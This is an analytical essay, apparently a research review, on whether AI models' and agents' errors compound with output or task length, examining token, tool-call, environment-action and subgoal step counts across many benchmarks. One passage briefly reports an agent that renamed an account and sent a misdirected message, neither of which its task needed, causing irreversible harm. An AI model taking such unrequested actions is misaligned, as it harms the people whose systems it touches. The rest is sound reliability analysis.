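Key tokens are those that depend on distant context or general knowledge, such as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic. The others mostly follow from grammar and the words just before them. Arbuzov and colleagues expect the error rate on these other tokens to approach zero as context accumulates.

If we set e_non to zero and write a for −ln(1 − e_key), the formula becomes P = exp(−a × k). The shape of the decline then depends on how k grows with n:

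- If k = c × n, then P = exp(−a × c × n). This is LeCun's exponential curve with a lower rate.
- If k = c × √n, then P = exp(−a × c × √n), a Weibull curve with shape 0.5, also known as a stretched exponential.
- If k = c × ln(n), then P = n^(−a × c), a power law. Each tenfold increase in length multiplies success by the same factor.

Arbuzov and colleagues discuss the second and third cases, and a fourth in which k stops growing. If a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens and e_key is 1%, all four cases give the same success rate at 1,000 tokens but very different rates for longer texts.

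| Growth of key tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 40.5% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| As the square root of length | 40.5% | 5.7% | 0.01% |
| As the logarithm of length | 40.5% | 29.9% | 22.1% |
| No growth beyond 90 | 40.5% | 40.5% | 40.5% |

These figures also assume that the other tokens carry no risk. If e_non stayed at 0.001%, it would multiply every success rate in the last column by about 0.37, and success in every row would eventually decline exponentially as length increased. Success can become constant only if e_non falls fast enough to keep the total risk from all the other tokens bounded.

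The growth rates are hypotheses, and Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k, e_key and e_non together on one benchmark. They take the share of key tokens, about 9%, from a 2024 study by Fang and colleagues, who compared how well a model predicts each token with long and short context and counted a token as key if the long context made the prediction much better. Models that predicted these tokens well also did well on long-context tests, while how well they predicted the other 91% had almost no relation to their test results.

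This is good evidence that some tokens matter more than others, but it does not support a slower decline. Arbuzov and colleagues describe the share of key tokens as "small and stable". If 9% of tokens are key at every length, k grows in proportion to n and the first row of the table applies. Their evidence that k might stop growing comes mainly from a system that compresses a model's context by 99% while losing less than 1.5% in accuracy. That shows how little of a text a model needs in order to use it, but not how many tokens could ruin a text the model writes.

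Whether a token depends on distant context also doesn't show whether a mistake in it would be fatal. A missing bracket in auth.ts could stop the whole program from running, but the bracket would probably not be a key token under the two-rate model's definition, because the nearby code is enough to show that it belongs there.

The definition of a key token determines whether anyone can identify one before a failure. Comparing long and short context works on any text, correct or not, but only after the text has been written. During a run, a harness could flag tokens about which the model is uncertain, but this would miss errors the model makes with high confidence. Defining key tokens as those that turned out to be fatal would be circular. None of these methods tells users the value of k before they hand over a job.

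### Tests of error against length

Miranda asks whether LeCun's formula describes systems that check their output at all. He proposes comparing the formula with a model in which the text can go off track and return. The checker could be Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Miranda reports no results, so the post proposes a test but doesn't provide evidence for either side.

The two models do make very different predictions. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking the text off track and a chance r of bringing it back, and the text succeeds if it is on track at the end. Then

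P(success) = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)^n

With e = 1% and r = 5%, success levels off at about 83%, whereas LeCun's formula gives 37% at 100 tokens and almost zero at 1,000. If time spent off track could end the run, as in Wang and colleagues' model, success would decline exponentially instead of levelling off, but more slowly than in LeCun's formula.

A flattening curve would not be conclusive, however, because mixing easy and hard problems also flattens the curve. Miranda's comparison would need problems of similar difficulty, or repeated attempts at each one.

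Measuring accuracy by position in the output avoids part of this problem. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) reports such measurements for very small models that add numbers. Three designs that apply the same layers repeatedly got only 8 to 10% of characters right in the last quarter of the output, about the same as guessing digits, though they were much more accurate earlier. Another design largely avoided the drop. The final quarter is also the hardest part to write, because the early digits often follow from local patterns, while the last part is most sensitive to earlier inconsistencies. The models are so small that the result is weak evidence about current large models, but it shows that the decline is not inevitable when a model writes one token at a time.

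### The version that survives

The exponential decline holds even when error rates differ between tokens. Majumdar proves a version with two main conditions. Every token must have at least some minimum chance ε of a serious error while the text is still acceptable, and later tokens must be unable to undo such an error. The chance that a text of n tokens is acceptable is then at most exp(−ε × n). This bound holds even if errors depend on each other, and paraphrases do not count as errors if the text is graded by meaning.

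A minimum above zero is plausible, because models usually pick each token by a random draw that gives even absurd choices a tiny chance. But the theorem doesn't specify how large ε is. If ε is 0.001%, an output of 100,000 tokens succeeds at most 37% of the time. If ε is one in a billion, the limit is 99.99%, and a decline that small would never matter in practice. The second condition fails when something catches mistakes along the way. Majumdar shows that adding a checker that finds and repairs errors in the text slows the decline, and expects this to work best where mistakes show up close to where they occur, as with brackets and types in code.

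*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) also supports LeCun's view. The paper derives an exponential decline for a single long chain of reasoning, in which small uncertainties accumulate, and recommends cutting the chain into short segments with a reset between them. If the risk per token were constant, cutting the chain would not help, because ten segments of 100 tokens would succeed exactly as often as one of 1,000. It helps only if the risk per token rises as a chain grows, or if the resets remove errors.

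LeCun's own criticism has shifted towards unfamiliar questions and the lack of planning. In the 2024 interview, he said that training can cover perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that there will always be a long tail of prompts on which a model produces nonsense. That argument doesn't depend on length, since a model can fail on an unfamiliar question in ten tokens. In the 2026 conversation with Manyika, he directed his criticism at a "pure LLM", which he distinguished from systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best. An agent that runs tests and edits again after a failure is not a pure LLM in this sense either.

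The argument is strongest for a long output that nobody checks and where every part matters, such as a list of 10,000 account numbers copied from one document to another. If the model has a constant chance of getting each number wrong and never rechecks its work, the chance of a fully correct list falls exponentially with its length. But the natural step in this task is the account number. Counting tokens would give the same forecast only if every account number took the same number of tokens.

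## Turns, tool calls and environment actions as steps

Entries in an agent's log seem like more natural steps than tokens. The harness records each model reply, tool call and result as a separate entry, so anyone with the log can count them.

### Counting one log

Wang and colleagues' example run, about Alex Turner, shows how much the step count can depend on the definition of a step. The log contains 201 events, and 98 of them are actions by the agent. Most of the others are presumably results, so counting every event would give roughly double the number of steps that counting only actions would. Only two of the actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the model.

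Those two actions caused all the harm, and resetting the agent would not have restored the account's old name. Environment actions are therefore a sensible unit for assessing harm, but a poor one for predicting success. The task required at least three changes: a message to the right colleague, a copy of the code and a running server. The agent made two changes, neither of which the task needed, yet by this count the run was about the right length.

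Many tasks require no environment actions. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs, most of them attempts to answer research questions. In 92 of these runs, the agent did not change any shared or outside system. If we count only changes to such systems, these 92 runs have a length of zero. Since p^0 = 1, the multiplicative model predicts that they would all succeed. Counting changes to files in the agent's own workspace would lengthen some of them, but an agent that searches the web and gives a wrong answer may not change any files either.

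What counts as a change is also debatable. For example, running a test suite can leave cache files behind. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares the state of a computer after each step, ignoring caches and logs.

### How the harness changes the counts

The auth.ts run has five tool calls but only four turns, because the model requested several calls in one reply. The same work would take six turns in a harness that accepts only one call per reply. If the harness offers only a terminal, the model can print both files with one command, then make the edit and rerun the tests with another.

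| Harness | Turns | Tool calls | Environment actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per reply | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Several calls per reply | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Terminal with combined commands | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The differences grow with repetitive work. To rename twenty files, an agent can make twenty tool calls, or write and run a short script in one call. Suppose each separate call has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, and the script, which is harder to get right, has a 5% chance. The agent then succeeds 95% of the time with the script and 82% of the time with separate calls, even though its error rate per tool call is five times as high with the script.

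*Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compares systems that used a code-analysis tool called Joern to answer the same 20 questions about Java programs, such as how a user's input reaches a particular database call. In one design, the model filled in a fixed form, which ordinary software turned into a query. This typically took one model call. In another, an agent chose among five tools and took between two and ten model calls. The number of model calls therefore depended on the design at least as much as on the task. With Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, the form produced the right result in 58% of attempts and the agent in 25%.

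Step counts also differ between coding harnesses, though not by a fixed factor. According to *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, runs in the SWE-agent harness usually have two to three times as many steps as runs in the OpenHands harness. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified and found almost no such gap. With Claude 4 Sonnet in both harnesses, the median run had 56 steps in SWE-agent and 60 in OpenHands. The two studies count steps differently and may have used different versions of the harnesses.

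The harness affects the success rate as well as the step count. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. An error rate per tool call therefore describes the model and harness together, and may not hold when either changes.

Even in a single harness, runs of nearly equal length can contain very different work. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two attempts in SWE-agent at a bug that needed a one-line fix. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in 37 actions, in which it reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked the result several times. GPT-4 failed after 36 actions, in which it made edits that produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

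### Runs that are long because they failed

Wang and colleagues describe a task that requires 20 operations but grows to 80 through repeated failures. Their example shows why realised length is a poor basis for an error rate. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its attempts at this task and takes 80 operations on average. If p is the probability that an operation succeeds, solving p^20 = 0.5 gives an error rate of 3.4% per required operation. Solving p^80 = 0.5 gives 0.86% per realised operation, which is about a quarter as high only because the retries are counted.

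The lower rate is easy to misuse. A user planning a task that requires 40 operations might apply the 0.86% rate and expect a 71% chance of success, whereas the 3.4% rate gives 25%. The lower rate also gives 25% when applied to the 160 operations that the 40 become, but the user can't know that number before the run. Tasks whose steps are fixed in advance avoid this problem because the designer can supply the required length.

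The average of 80 can also obscure the effect of failure on run length. If every successful run took 20 operations and every failed run took 140, a plot of success against realised length would fall from 100% at 20 operations to zero at 140, even though every run attempted the same task. The drop would occur because failure lengthened the runs, as in the Alex Turner run, rather than because length caused failure.

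Real data have a similar pattern, but with more than one cause. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that failed runs were longer than successful ones for all 19 agents, by between 14% and 112%. This is partly because agents fail more often on hard tasks, which take more steps whatever the outcome. When different agents were compared on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. This may be because agents that spent a larger share of their steps checking their work tended to solve more tasks.

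Neither comparison isolates the effect of mistakes on length, because the first mixes easy and hard tasks and the second mixes strong and weak agents. A cleaner approach is to compare repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) does this to test whether failure-prediction methods detect anything beyond task difficulty.

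Successful runs also contain retries, so discarding failed runs would not make realised length equal to required length. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that agents retry the same failed tool after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run eventually succeeds.

### Step limits and runs cut short

Many harnesses stop a run after a set number of steps. Shen and colleagues set the limit at 100 on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3.6-27B reached it in 8% of runs and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B in 48%. The smaller model's average of 85 steps would have been higher without the limit.

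A run that reaches the limit has failed for the user, but the agent may not have made a fatal mistake. Survival analysts call such a run censored, meaning observation ended before the event of interest. The treatment of censored runs can greatly change the estimated hazard rate. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 34% of its runs. If none of the runs that reached the limit succeeded, 100 runs contain 34 successes, 48 runs stopped by the limit and 18 other failures, over about 8,500 steps. Counting all 66 failures as fatal mistakes gives a hazard rate of 0.78% per step, while counting only the 18 gives 0.21%. The true rate is probably somewhere in between, since some of the stopped runs must already have been hopeless.

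Stopping rules can determine whether failed runs are longer or shorter than successful ones. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 runs from four benchmarks. On GAIA, a set of research questions, failed runs averaged 7.8 steps and successful ones 4.0. On BFCL, a test of tool use, failed runs were shorter, averaging 9.6 steps against 11.5 for successful ones. They attribute the shorter failed runs to BFCL's rule that a round ends as soon as the model replies without calling a tool.

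Some runs end because of a fault outside the agents. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents led by an orchestrator. In 26 runs, the model provider's content filter had crashed the orchestrator, and in 25 of those the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed the orchestrator for four of these 25 failures and another agent for the other 21. Some of the runs may already have been failing. But if the filter ended any run that could still have succeeded, an error rate that attributes every failure to an agent's step would be too high.

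### A rate inferred from the total

Narasimhan uses the multiplicative model to explain why the agent did so badly on the Java questions. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the agent took 4.8 steps on average. Narasimhan assumes that each step succeeds 90% of the time and calculates that the agent would finish about 59% of its tasks (60% if computed with exactly 4.8 steps). The measured success rate was 25%.

The measured 25% success rate over 4.8 steps implies that each step succeeds 75% of the time. The agent made only 3.9 tool calls per run, presumably because the closing reply calls no tool, and counting tool calls as steps gives a success rate of 70% per call. We derived both rates from the 25% and could have done so whatever had caused the failures, so they aren't evidence that errors compound. Narasimhan acknowledges that the experiment did not isolate compounding as the cause.

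The individual results don't clearly suggest a constant risk per step. The agent attempted each of the 20 tasks three times. It succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts at six of the tasks and in none of the 42 attempts at the other 14. Some tasks could have been beyond it. The three attempts at each task could also have been nearly identical, since Narasimhan ran the models with almost no randomness.

The average of 4.8 steps is also a realised length and has the same problems as other realised lengths. Eight of the 60 runs reached the limit of ten steps without an answer, and without them the average would be about 4.0. Two smaller models averaged only 3.1 and 2.8 steps. If each step had a 90% chance of success, they should have succeeded 72% and 74% of the time, more often than the larger model, but both succeeded only 15% of the time. Their runs were short because they tended to answer before they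 had gathered enough information.

### Judging individual steps

Measuring an error rate per step directly requires someone to decide which steps are wrong. Fan and colleagues used trained annotators to label 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect. Two people labelled each step independently and agreed 89.1% of the time. The neutral label is for reasonable steps that achieve little, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error. These steps were the hardest for AI judges to classify, and the judges often marked them as correct. Whether an exploratory step was useful may only become clear later in the run.

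How we count neutral steps changes the error rate. Suppose a run has seven correct steps, two neutral ones and one incorrect one. The error rate is 10% if neutral steps count as successes, 12.5% if we leave them out and 30% if they count as errors.

An agent can take an incorrect step and still complete its task. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, successful runs averaged 12.6 steps, of which 8%, or about one per run, were incorrect.

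Fan and colleagues' labelling rule also affects the error rate. After an error, annotators mark every step that depends on it as incorrect until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. An agent that makes its first mistake at step 5 and stops has an error rate of 20%, but if it builds on the mistake for 15 more steps, the rate is 80%, even though it went wrong at the same point. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five models that produced the runs, but a relatively high share of correct steps because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks. The labelling rule probably explains much of this result. Comparing the position of the first error would avoid this distortion.

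Finding the error that caused a failure is harder still. Wang and colleagues had a language model, Claude, trace the origin of each failure, then compared its answers with the steps that human annotators had marked as decisive. Of 88 runs, Claude placed the origin before the decisive step in 37, at the same step in 40 and after it in 11. They disagreed partly because the humans looked for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, whereas Claude looked for the earliest fault that led to it. In the 37 runs where Claude chose an earlier step, the wrong assumption had usually appeared in a plan or list of facts before the agent acted on it. No human repeated Claude's annotation, so we can't tell from this comparison which label is more accurate.

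Shen and colleagues tested such labels on 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B. Four AI judges had marked what they considered the first mistake in each run. The researchers restored the computer to its state after a given step and let the agent continue from there many times. If the run went wrong at that step, a smaller share of continuations should succeed after it than before it. For 66% of the judges' labels, the agent's chance of success did not drop at the marked step. A human annotator did only a little better, with no drop at five of the ten steps tested.

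These experiments also test the assumption that a run fails at one step. Under the multiplicative model, an agent's chance of success rises slightly with every correct step, then falls to zero at the fatal mistake, so one step should account for the whole loss. But in 30 of the 47 runs, no single drop accounted for even half of the loss. Some of this may be noise, because many estimates are based on only eight continuations. The chance of success can also fall without any mistake as the agent runs out of steps. When Shen and colleagues reran ten cases with the full step limit restored, eight kept the same classification. Many of these failures probably had no single fatal step, which makes it hard to say what an error rate per step would measure.

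The experiments also suggest that editing a file may not be riskier than opening one. Reading accounted for 81% of the steps with the largest drop in the agent's chance of success, close to its 75% share of all steps, while edits accounted for 6%. In one run, the chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 when a file search led the agent to the wrong part of the program. The later edit only implemented the mistaken diagnosis. These locations are approximate, because the method finds the exact step in only 28% of simulated cases. Still, the results are modest evidence that reading and other tool calls carry similar risks, which a fixed error rate per tool call requires.

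### Equal counts in web and robot tasks

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) define a task's required length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need to finish it. Buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight actions, including a search, a price filter and the checkout.

Short tasks that agents could solve were lengthened in two ways. Operating-system and database tasks were given extra steps, such as permission checks and filters. Web and robot tasks were made by combining several short tasks into one. In one web task, the agent must find out what customers think of a brush and how much the latest cancelled and latest pending orders cost. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet attempted tasks in all four domains.

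Success fell sharply in every domain, after very few extensions for web agents and later for agents on operating-system and database tasks. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest level to 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three. If the error rate per step were constant, the fall from 93% to 41% would require about twelve times as many steps. The percentages match nine tasks attempted three times each, so the 93% reflects only two failures and the multiple is very uncertain. With one failure it would be about 24, and with three it would be about 8.

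In the web and operating-system domains, task selection may exaggerate the first drop in score. Wang, Bai and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a preliminary run. If some of those successes were lucky, the model's score would have dropped on a second attempt even at the original length.

An action also means something different in each domain. The robot agent writes its whole plan at once, as a list of commands to move the gripper, close it, open it or return the robot to its starting position, and software then carries out the list. The web agent clicks on one thing at a time and sees the resulting page before it chooses the next action. Eight actions therefore take the web agent eight turns but may take the robot agent only one, with no opportunity to correct a mistake partway through.

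Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest tentatively comparing 60% success at 15 web actions with 60% at eight robot actions. Under the multiplicative model, these figures imply error rates of 3.3% per web action and 6.2% per robot action. But the difference might come from the harness. If the robot agent could look at the table after each movement, its error rate might fall without any change to the AI model or the task.

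Their published results don't allow such a calculation anyway, because they plot success against the number of subtasks or extensions. An extension typically adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task, or two or three filtering operations to a database task. Combining web tasks adds however many clicks each one needs. Success on web tasks could collapse early because each action is more likely to fail, or only because each added task requires more actions.

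## Subgoals and minimal operations as steps

Step counts taken from a log depend on how the agent worked. We can instead count the operations or intermediate results that any correct solution requires. Retries then don't add to the task's length, and the count is the same for every agent. However, two correct solutions may require different operations or intermediate results.

### A task with a known number of steps

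Sinha and colleagues designed a task that largely avoids this problem. The model receives a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. The experimenters then name words from the dictionary, and the model replies with the running total of their values. One step is looking up one word's value and adding it to the total. In the sample prompt, "alarm" has the value 88 and "coach" has −31, so the total after these two words is 57. "Doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) bring it down to −39.

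The running-total task is meant to separate planning from execution. For an agent that books flights, planning is deciding what to check about each flight, and execution is fetching each fact and combining it with what the agent already has. In the running-total task, the named words are the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the model can only make errors in execution.

Sinha and colleagues use five measures. A turn here is one reply by the model, and a task's length is the number of turns times K.

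| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Step accuracy | share of runs in which the model updates the total correctly at a given step, even if the total was already wrong |
| Turn accuracy | the same for a whole turn |
| Turn complexity (K) | number of steps the model must carry out per turn |
| Task accuracy | share of runs without any mistake up to a given step |
| Horizon length | first step at which task accuracy drops below a chosen level, normally 50% |

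Suppose the model gets one word per turn and the correct totals are 88, 57, −7 and −39. It answers 88, 57, −6 and −38. Its last answer is wrong, but the update from −6 to −38 correctly adds −32. Three of its four steps therefore count as correct, while the run counts as a failure from the third step on.

*LUMINA* (2026) tests Qwen3 models in small artificial worlds and reports that more than 60% of steps were correct even at lengths where nearly every task failed. The multiplicative model predicts roughly this result, since ten steps that each have a 60% chance of being correct will all be correct only 0.6% of the time.

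### One step per turn

Sinha and colleagues gave seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families one word per turn and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that drop would have taken 69 turns. Qwen3-32B must have averaged less than about 95.5% per step, so its accuracy on the first step was a poor guide to its accuracy on later ones.

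Testing the two halves of a step separately also failed to predict how well models would do on the whole step repeated many times. Models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up values, or only had to add two numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and kept a running total, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Counting look-ups and additions as separate steps, measuring each alone and multiplying the results would therefore have greatly overestimated success. Regrouping small steps into large ones works only if a small step is as reliable in combination as it is alone.

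To measure how much the models' own mistakes contributed to the decline, the experimenters replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and checked the model's accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models had become less accurate by then even when every earlier answer was correct, so the length of the conversation caused some of the decline by itself. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still nearly perfect when the earlier answers were all correct, but their accuracy also fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

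Qwen3 models that reason before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Showing only the most recent turns helped models that don't reason, which is possible here because the latest total contains everything they need. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals had mixed results, partly because the checks filled up the context and contained mistakes of their own.

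Steps more alike than these would be hard to find, but the error rate still depended on what came before, so choosing equal steps does not make p constant.

### Many steps in one turn

Sinha and colleagues also searched for the largest K at which a model gave the right total at least 80% of the time in a single reply. Without written reasoning, even the largest models failed beyond about six words. These are the results for reasoning models as of 2025, with the error rate per step that each would imply if it were constant:

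| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

The figures are rough because each model had only 20 to 50 sets of words. They also use a stricter threshold than the multi-turn test. At a constant error rate, GPT-5 would reach 50% at about 6,760 steps.

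The difficulty of a fixed number of steps can depend on how they are divided into turns. An appendix to the paper tests this by keeping the total number of steps fixed and varying K, the number of steps per turn. Qwen3 32B did worse with many small turns. Gemma 3 12B did best with either very small or very large turns and failed badly in between. No value of K was consistently best, so a horizon measured in steps means little unless K is given with it.

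The increase in difficulty from one step per turn to two can be especially large. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) had models track a simple machine that changes state according to fixed rules. Performance collapsed when each prompt contained two actions instead of one, and largely recovered when the models could write down the state in between. Sinha and colleagues found the same pattern in the running-total task, where all seven models could handle two words per turn with reasoning but none could without it.

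A list of K words also may not require K steps in a row. Eight numbers can be added in three rounds, by adding four pairs, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Sinha and colleagues point out that a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, could in theory add a list of any length in a fixed number of layers. A model that learned to do this would score well without carrying out a long sequence of steps. The multi-turn version rules out this shortcut, because the model receives the next word only after it has answered the previous one.

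One look-up and one addition per word is the obvious method, but it may not be the shortest. With 100 words in the dictionary, a list of 2,176 contains each word about 22 times on average. A model could count how often each word occurs, look up its value once and multiply. It would then need 100 look-ups instead of 2,176, though it might miscount.

None of this alone refutes the multiplicative model. If K operations must all succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, the chance of overall success is p^K whether they happen in sequence or in parallel. But a mistake in one parallel operation can't affect the others, whereas in the multi-turn test earlier mistakes made later ones more likely.

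To make the single-turn task less open to shortcuts, Sinha and colleagues replaced the numbers with 2×2 matrices (square grids of four numbers) and the sum with a product. Theorists generally believe that a fixed number of layers isn't enough to compute such a product. No model could multiply even two matrices without reasoning, while models that reasoned did much better. However, the matrices can be multiplied in pairs, so 1,024 matrices take ten rounds rather than 1,023 multiplications in a row.

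### Newer models

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, ran a similar test on newer models. Their version has no dictionary. A single prompt gives the model a starting value and a list of numbers to add or subtract. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra were still reliable at 320 updates, the longest list in the test. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached its limit, the length beyond which most answers are wrong, at 276. The lists were too short to show whether Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Terra could match GPT-5's 2,176.

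In another of their tasks, each word in a shuffled list points to another, and the model has to follow the chain to its end. With the natural method, the model must find each link before it can look for the next, so the steps are sequential. Claude Sonnet 5 managed about 299 links, and GPT-5.6 Terra was still reliable at 320.

The main experiment was simpler still. Models had to count identical items, such as a row of letter a's separated by commas. Claude Sonnet 5 could count only to 89, although adding one is surely no harder than adding 47 or subtracting 82. Dai and Fan's explanation is that the numbers in a varied list act as landmarks, so the model can tell which ones it has dealt with, whereas every letter a looks the same. A model can thus get more than three times as far on one task as on another, even when both require the same number of additions.

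The counting failures do not fit the multiplicative model either. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% as the list grew by only a tenth of the language model's counting limit. With a constant error rate per item, the list would have to grow to about seven times its original length for accuracy to fall that far. The language models seem to run out of some capacity, rather than face a small risk of error at each item.

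*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a model computing an MD5 hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data, through a chain of tool calls in which each depends on earlier results. The paper presents the 196-step transcript as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors. Taking the most common of several answers to each small operation made the arithmetic reliable, so a step in this chain includes its own safeguard against error. The standard description of MD5 has 64 operations for each block of data, so even with a published algorithm, the number of steps depends on how someone divides the work.

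### Tasks with more than one correct plan

In the running-total task, a model that uses the wrong words will almost certainly get the wrong total. In most real tasks, departing from the expected steps is less likely to cause failure. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may succeed with a different plan from the expected one, and that the number of actions and the accuracy of each can depend on the plan.

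They had a related difficulty when they looked for the effect of earlier errors in realistic settings. After reading annotated failures from three benchmarks, they estimated that a similar effect had occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). But they warn that judging which steps are correct is subjective on such tasks.

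Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest finding a task's required length from expert demonstrations, formal specifications or a program that solves the task. But one of the eight actions in their headphone-buying task is sorting the results by rating, which the instruction doesn't ask for. An agent could skip the sorting and buy the first pair under $200 in seven actions. A sensible shopper would sort, so eight is the length of a good solution but not of the shortest one.

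Their method of combining tasks raises the same question. The length of a combined robot task can include checks between its parts, such as whether the robot knocked over a cylinder while stacking cubes. A robot that makes no mistakes could skip these checks.

One of the three subgoals we counted in the auth.ts repair, confirming the repair, is optional too. An agent that edits the program correctly and stops there has still fixed the tests. If we drop the confirmation, the task has two subgoals. If we keep it, it counts as one more chance to fail in the multiplicative model, even though rerunning the tests makes success more likely because the agent can then correct a bad edit.

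### Who decides what the subgoals are

Several recent benchmarks score intermediate results as well as the final outcome. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that look at screenshots and control a computer's mouse and keyboard. Its 305 tasks have between 2 and 27 subgoals each, with an average of 9.2.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, drafted the subgoals. It was instructed to give each one a single objective in a single application, and to phrase it so that an agent has either achieved it or not. Human annotators then removed overlaps, filled gaps and corrected the order. They skipped tasks whose later subgoals did not depend on earlier ones, unless they could fix the list.

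In an example from the annotators' guidelines, the agent must open a presentation, add a slide at the end, title it "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name. The guidelines call this list of subgoals "one valid decomposition". A careful person might instead save the file under its new name before changing anything, and an agent with a terminal could produce the new file with a script and never open the presentation program. Annotators could assign an action only to the current subgoal or the next one on the list, so they would have trouble scoring a run that followed a different order.

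Subgoals also differ in how much work they require. In one task, a quarterly business review, the first of 13 subgoals is to create a workbook with several sheets of revenue and expense data, and the ninth is to add an agenda slide to a presentation. The multiplicative model assigns both the same chance of failure. The subgoals are also less strictly ordered than intended, since an agent could write the accompanying report's headings before putting a chart in the workbook.

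Wang, Zhang and colleagues had two people label each run independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.99 for which subgoal an action was aimed at, 0.94 for whether the action completed it, 0.87 for whether the action made progress and 0.85 for whether the subgoal was possible. This is excellent agreement, but both people worked from the same list of subgoals, so it doesn't show that they would have written the same list themselves.

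Expert approval of a list has the same limitation. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026), experts rated milestones that a model had written for agents that operate apps on a screen, judging whether the things described existed, the order was workable and the level of detail was appropriate. The average score was 4.42 out of 5, but a list half as long might have scored just as well. The milestones also closely follow the trained agent's strategy, so they are less suitable for measuring what the task requires of any agent.

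*AndroidLens* (2025), a benchmark of phone tasks, deals with one of these problems by allowing some milestones to come in any order. An AI judge checks the ordered milestones in sequence and the unordered ones as a group. This helps when agents do the same things in a different order, but not when they reach the goal by doing different things.

Subgoals still have an advantage over actions. In OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol took an average of 4.9 actions for each subgoal it completed, Claude Sonnet 5 took 9.9 and MiniMax M3 took 21.2. The same work would be more than four times as long for MiniMax M3 as for GPT-5.6 Sol if counted in actions, but the same length for all three agents if counted in subgoals.

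### From completed subgoals to an error rate

A benchmark that scores subgoals usually reports the share completed. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), for instance, has an AI judge check each milestone separately and averages the results into a "progress rate". In the multiplicative model, p is the chance of completing a subgoal once the agent has reached it, which is not the same as the share completed.

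In the runs that people annotated for OSWorld-Pro, agents completed 65.3% of all subgoals. They never attempted 23.1%, presumably in many cases because they had got stuck earlier, and another 2.0% were impossible. They completed about 87% of the possible subgoals they attempted. The error rate per subgoal is about 13% if we leave out unattempted subgoals, and about 33% if we count them as failures.

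The published scores for individual models show how inaccurate a forecast can be. The last column below gives the forecast, which is the share of completed subgoals raised to the power of 9.2, the average number of subgoals per task.

| Model | Subgoals completed | Tasks with every subgoal completed | Forecast from the share of subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | 74.8% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 75.7% | 24% |
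| Kimi K3 | 58.0% | 39.3% | 0.7% |

All three models finished far more tasks than forecast. Variation in the number of subgoals explains some of the gap, but the main reason is probably that incomplete subgoals cluster in the same runs. An agent that gets stuck at the third of nine subgoals may leave seven incomplete because of a single failure.

To finish 75.7% of tasks with nine subgoals each, Claude Opus 5 would need about a 97% chance of completing each subgoal. If it also stopped each task at its first failure, it would complete about 86% of all subgoals, which is almost exactly its actual score. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives about 85%, well below its actual 93.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol either tended to fail near the end of tasks or missed subgoals and went on to complete later ones. If it often did the latter, the subgoals depend on each other less than the benchmark is meant to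 require.

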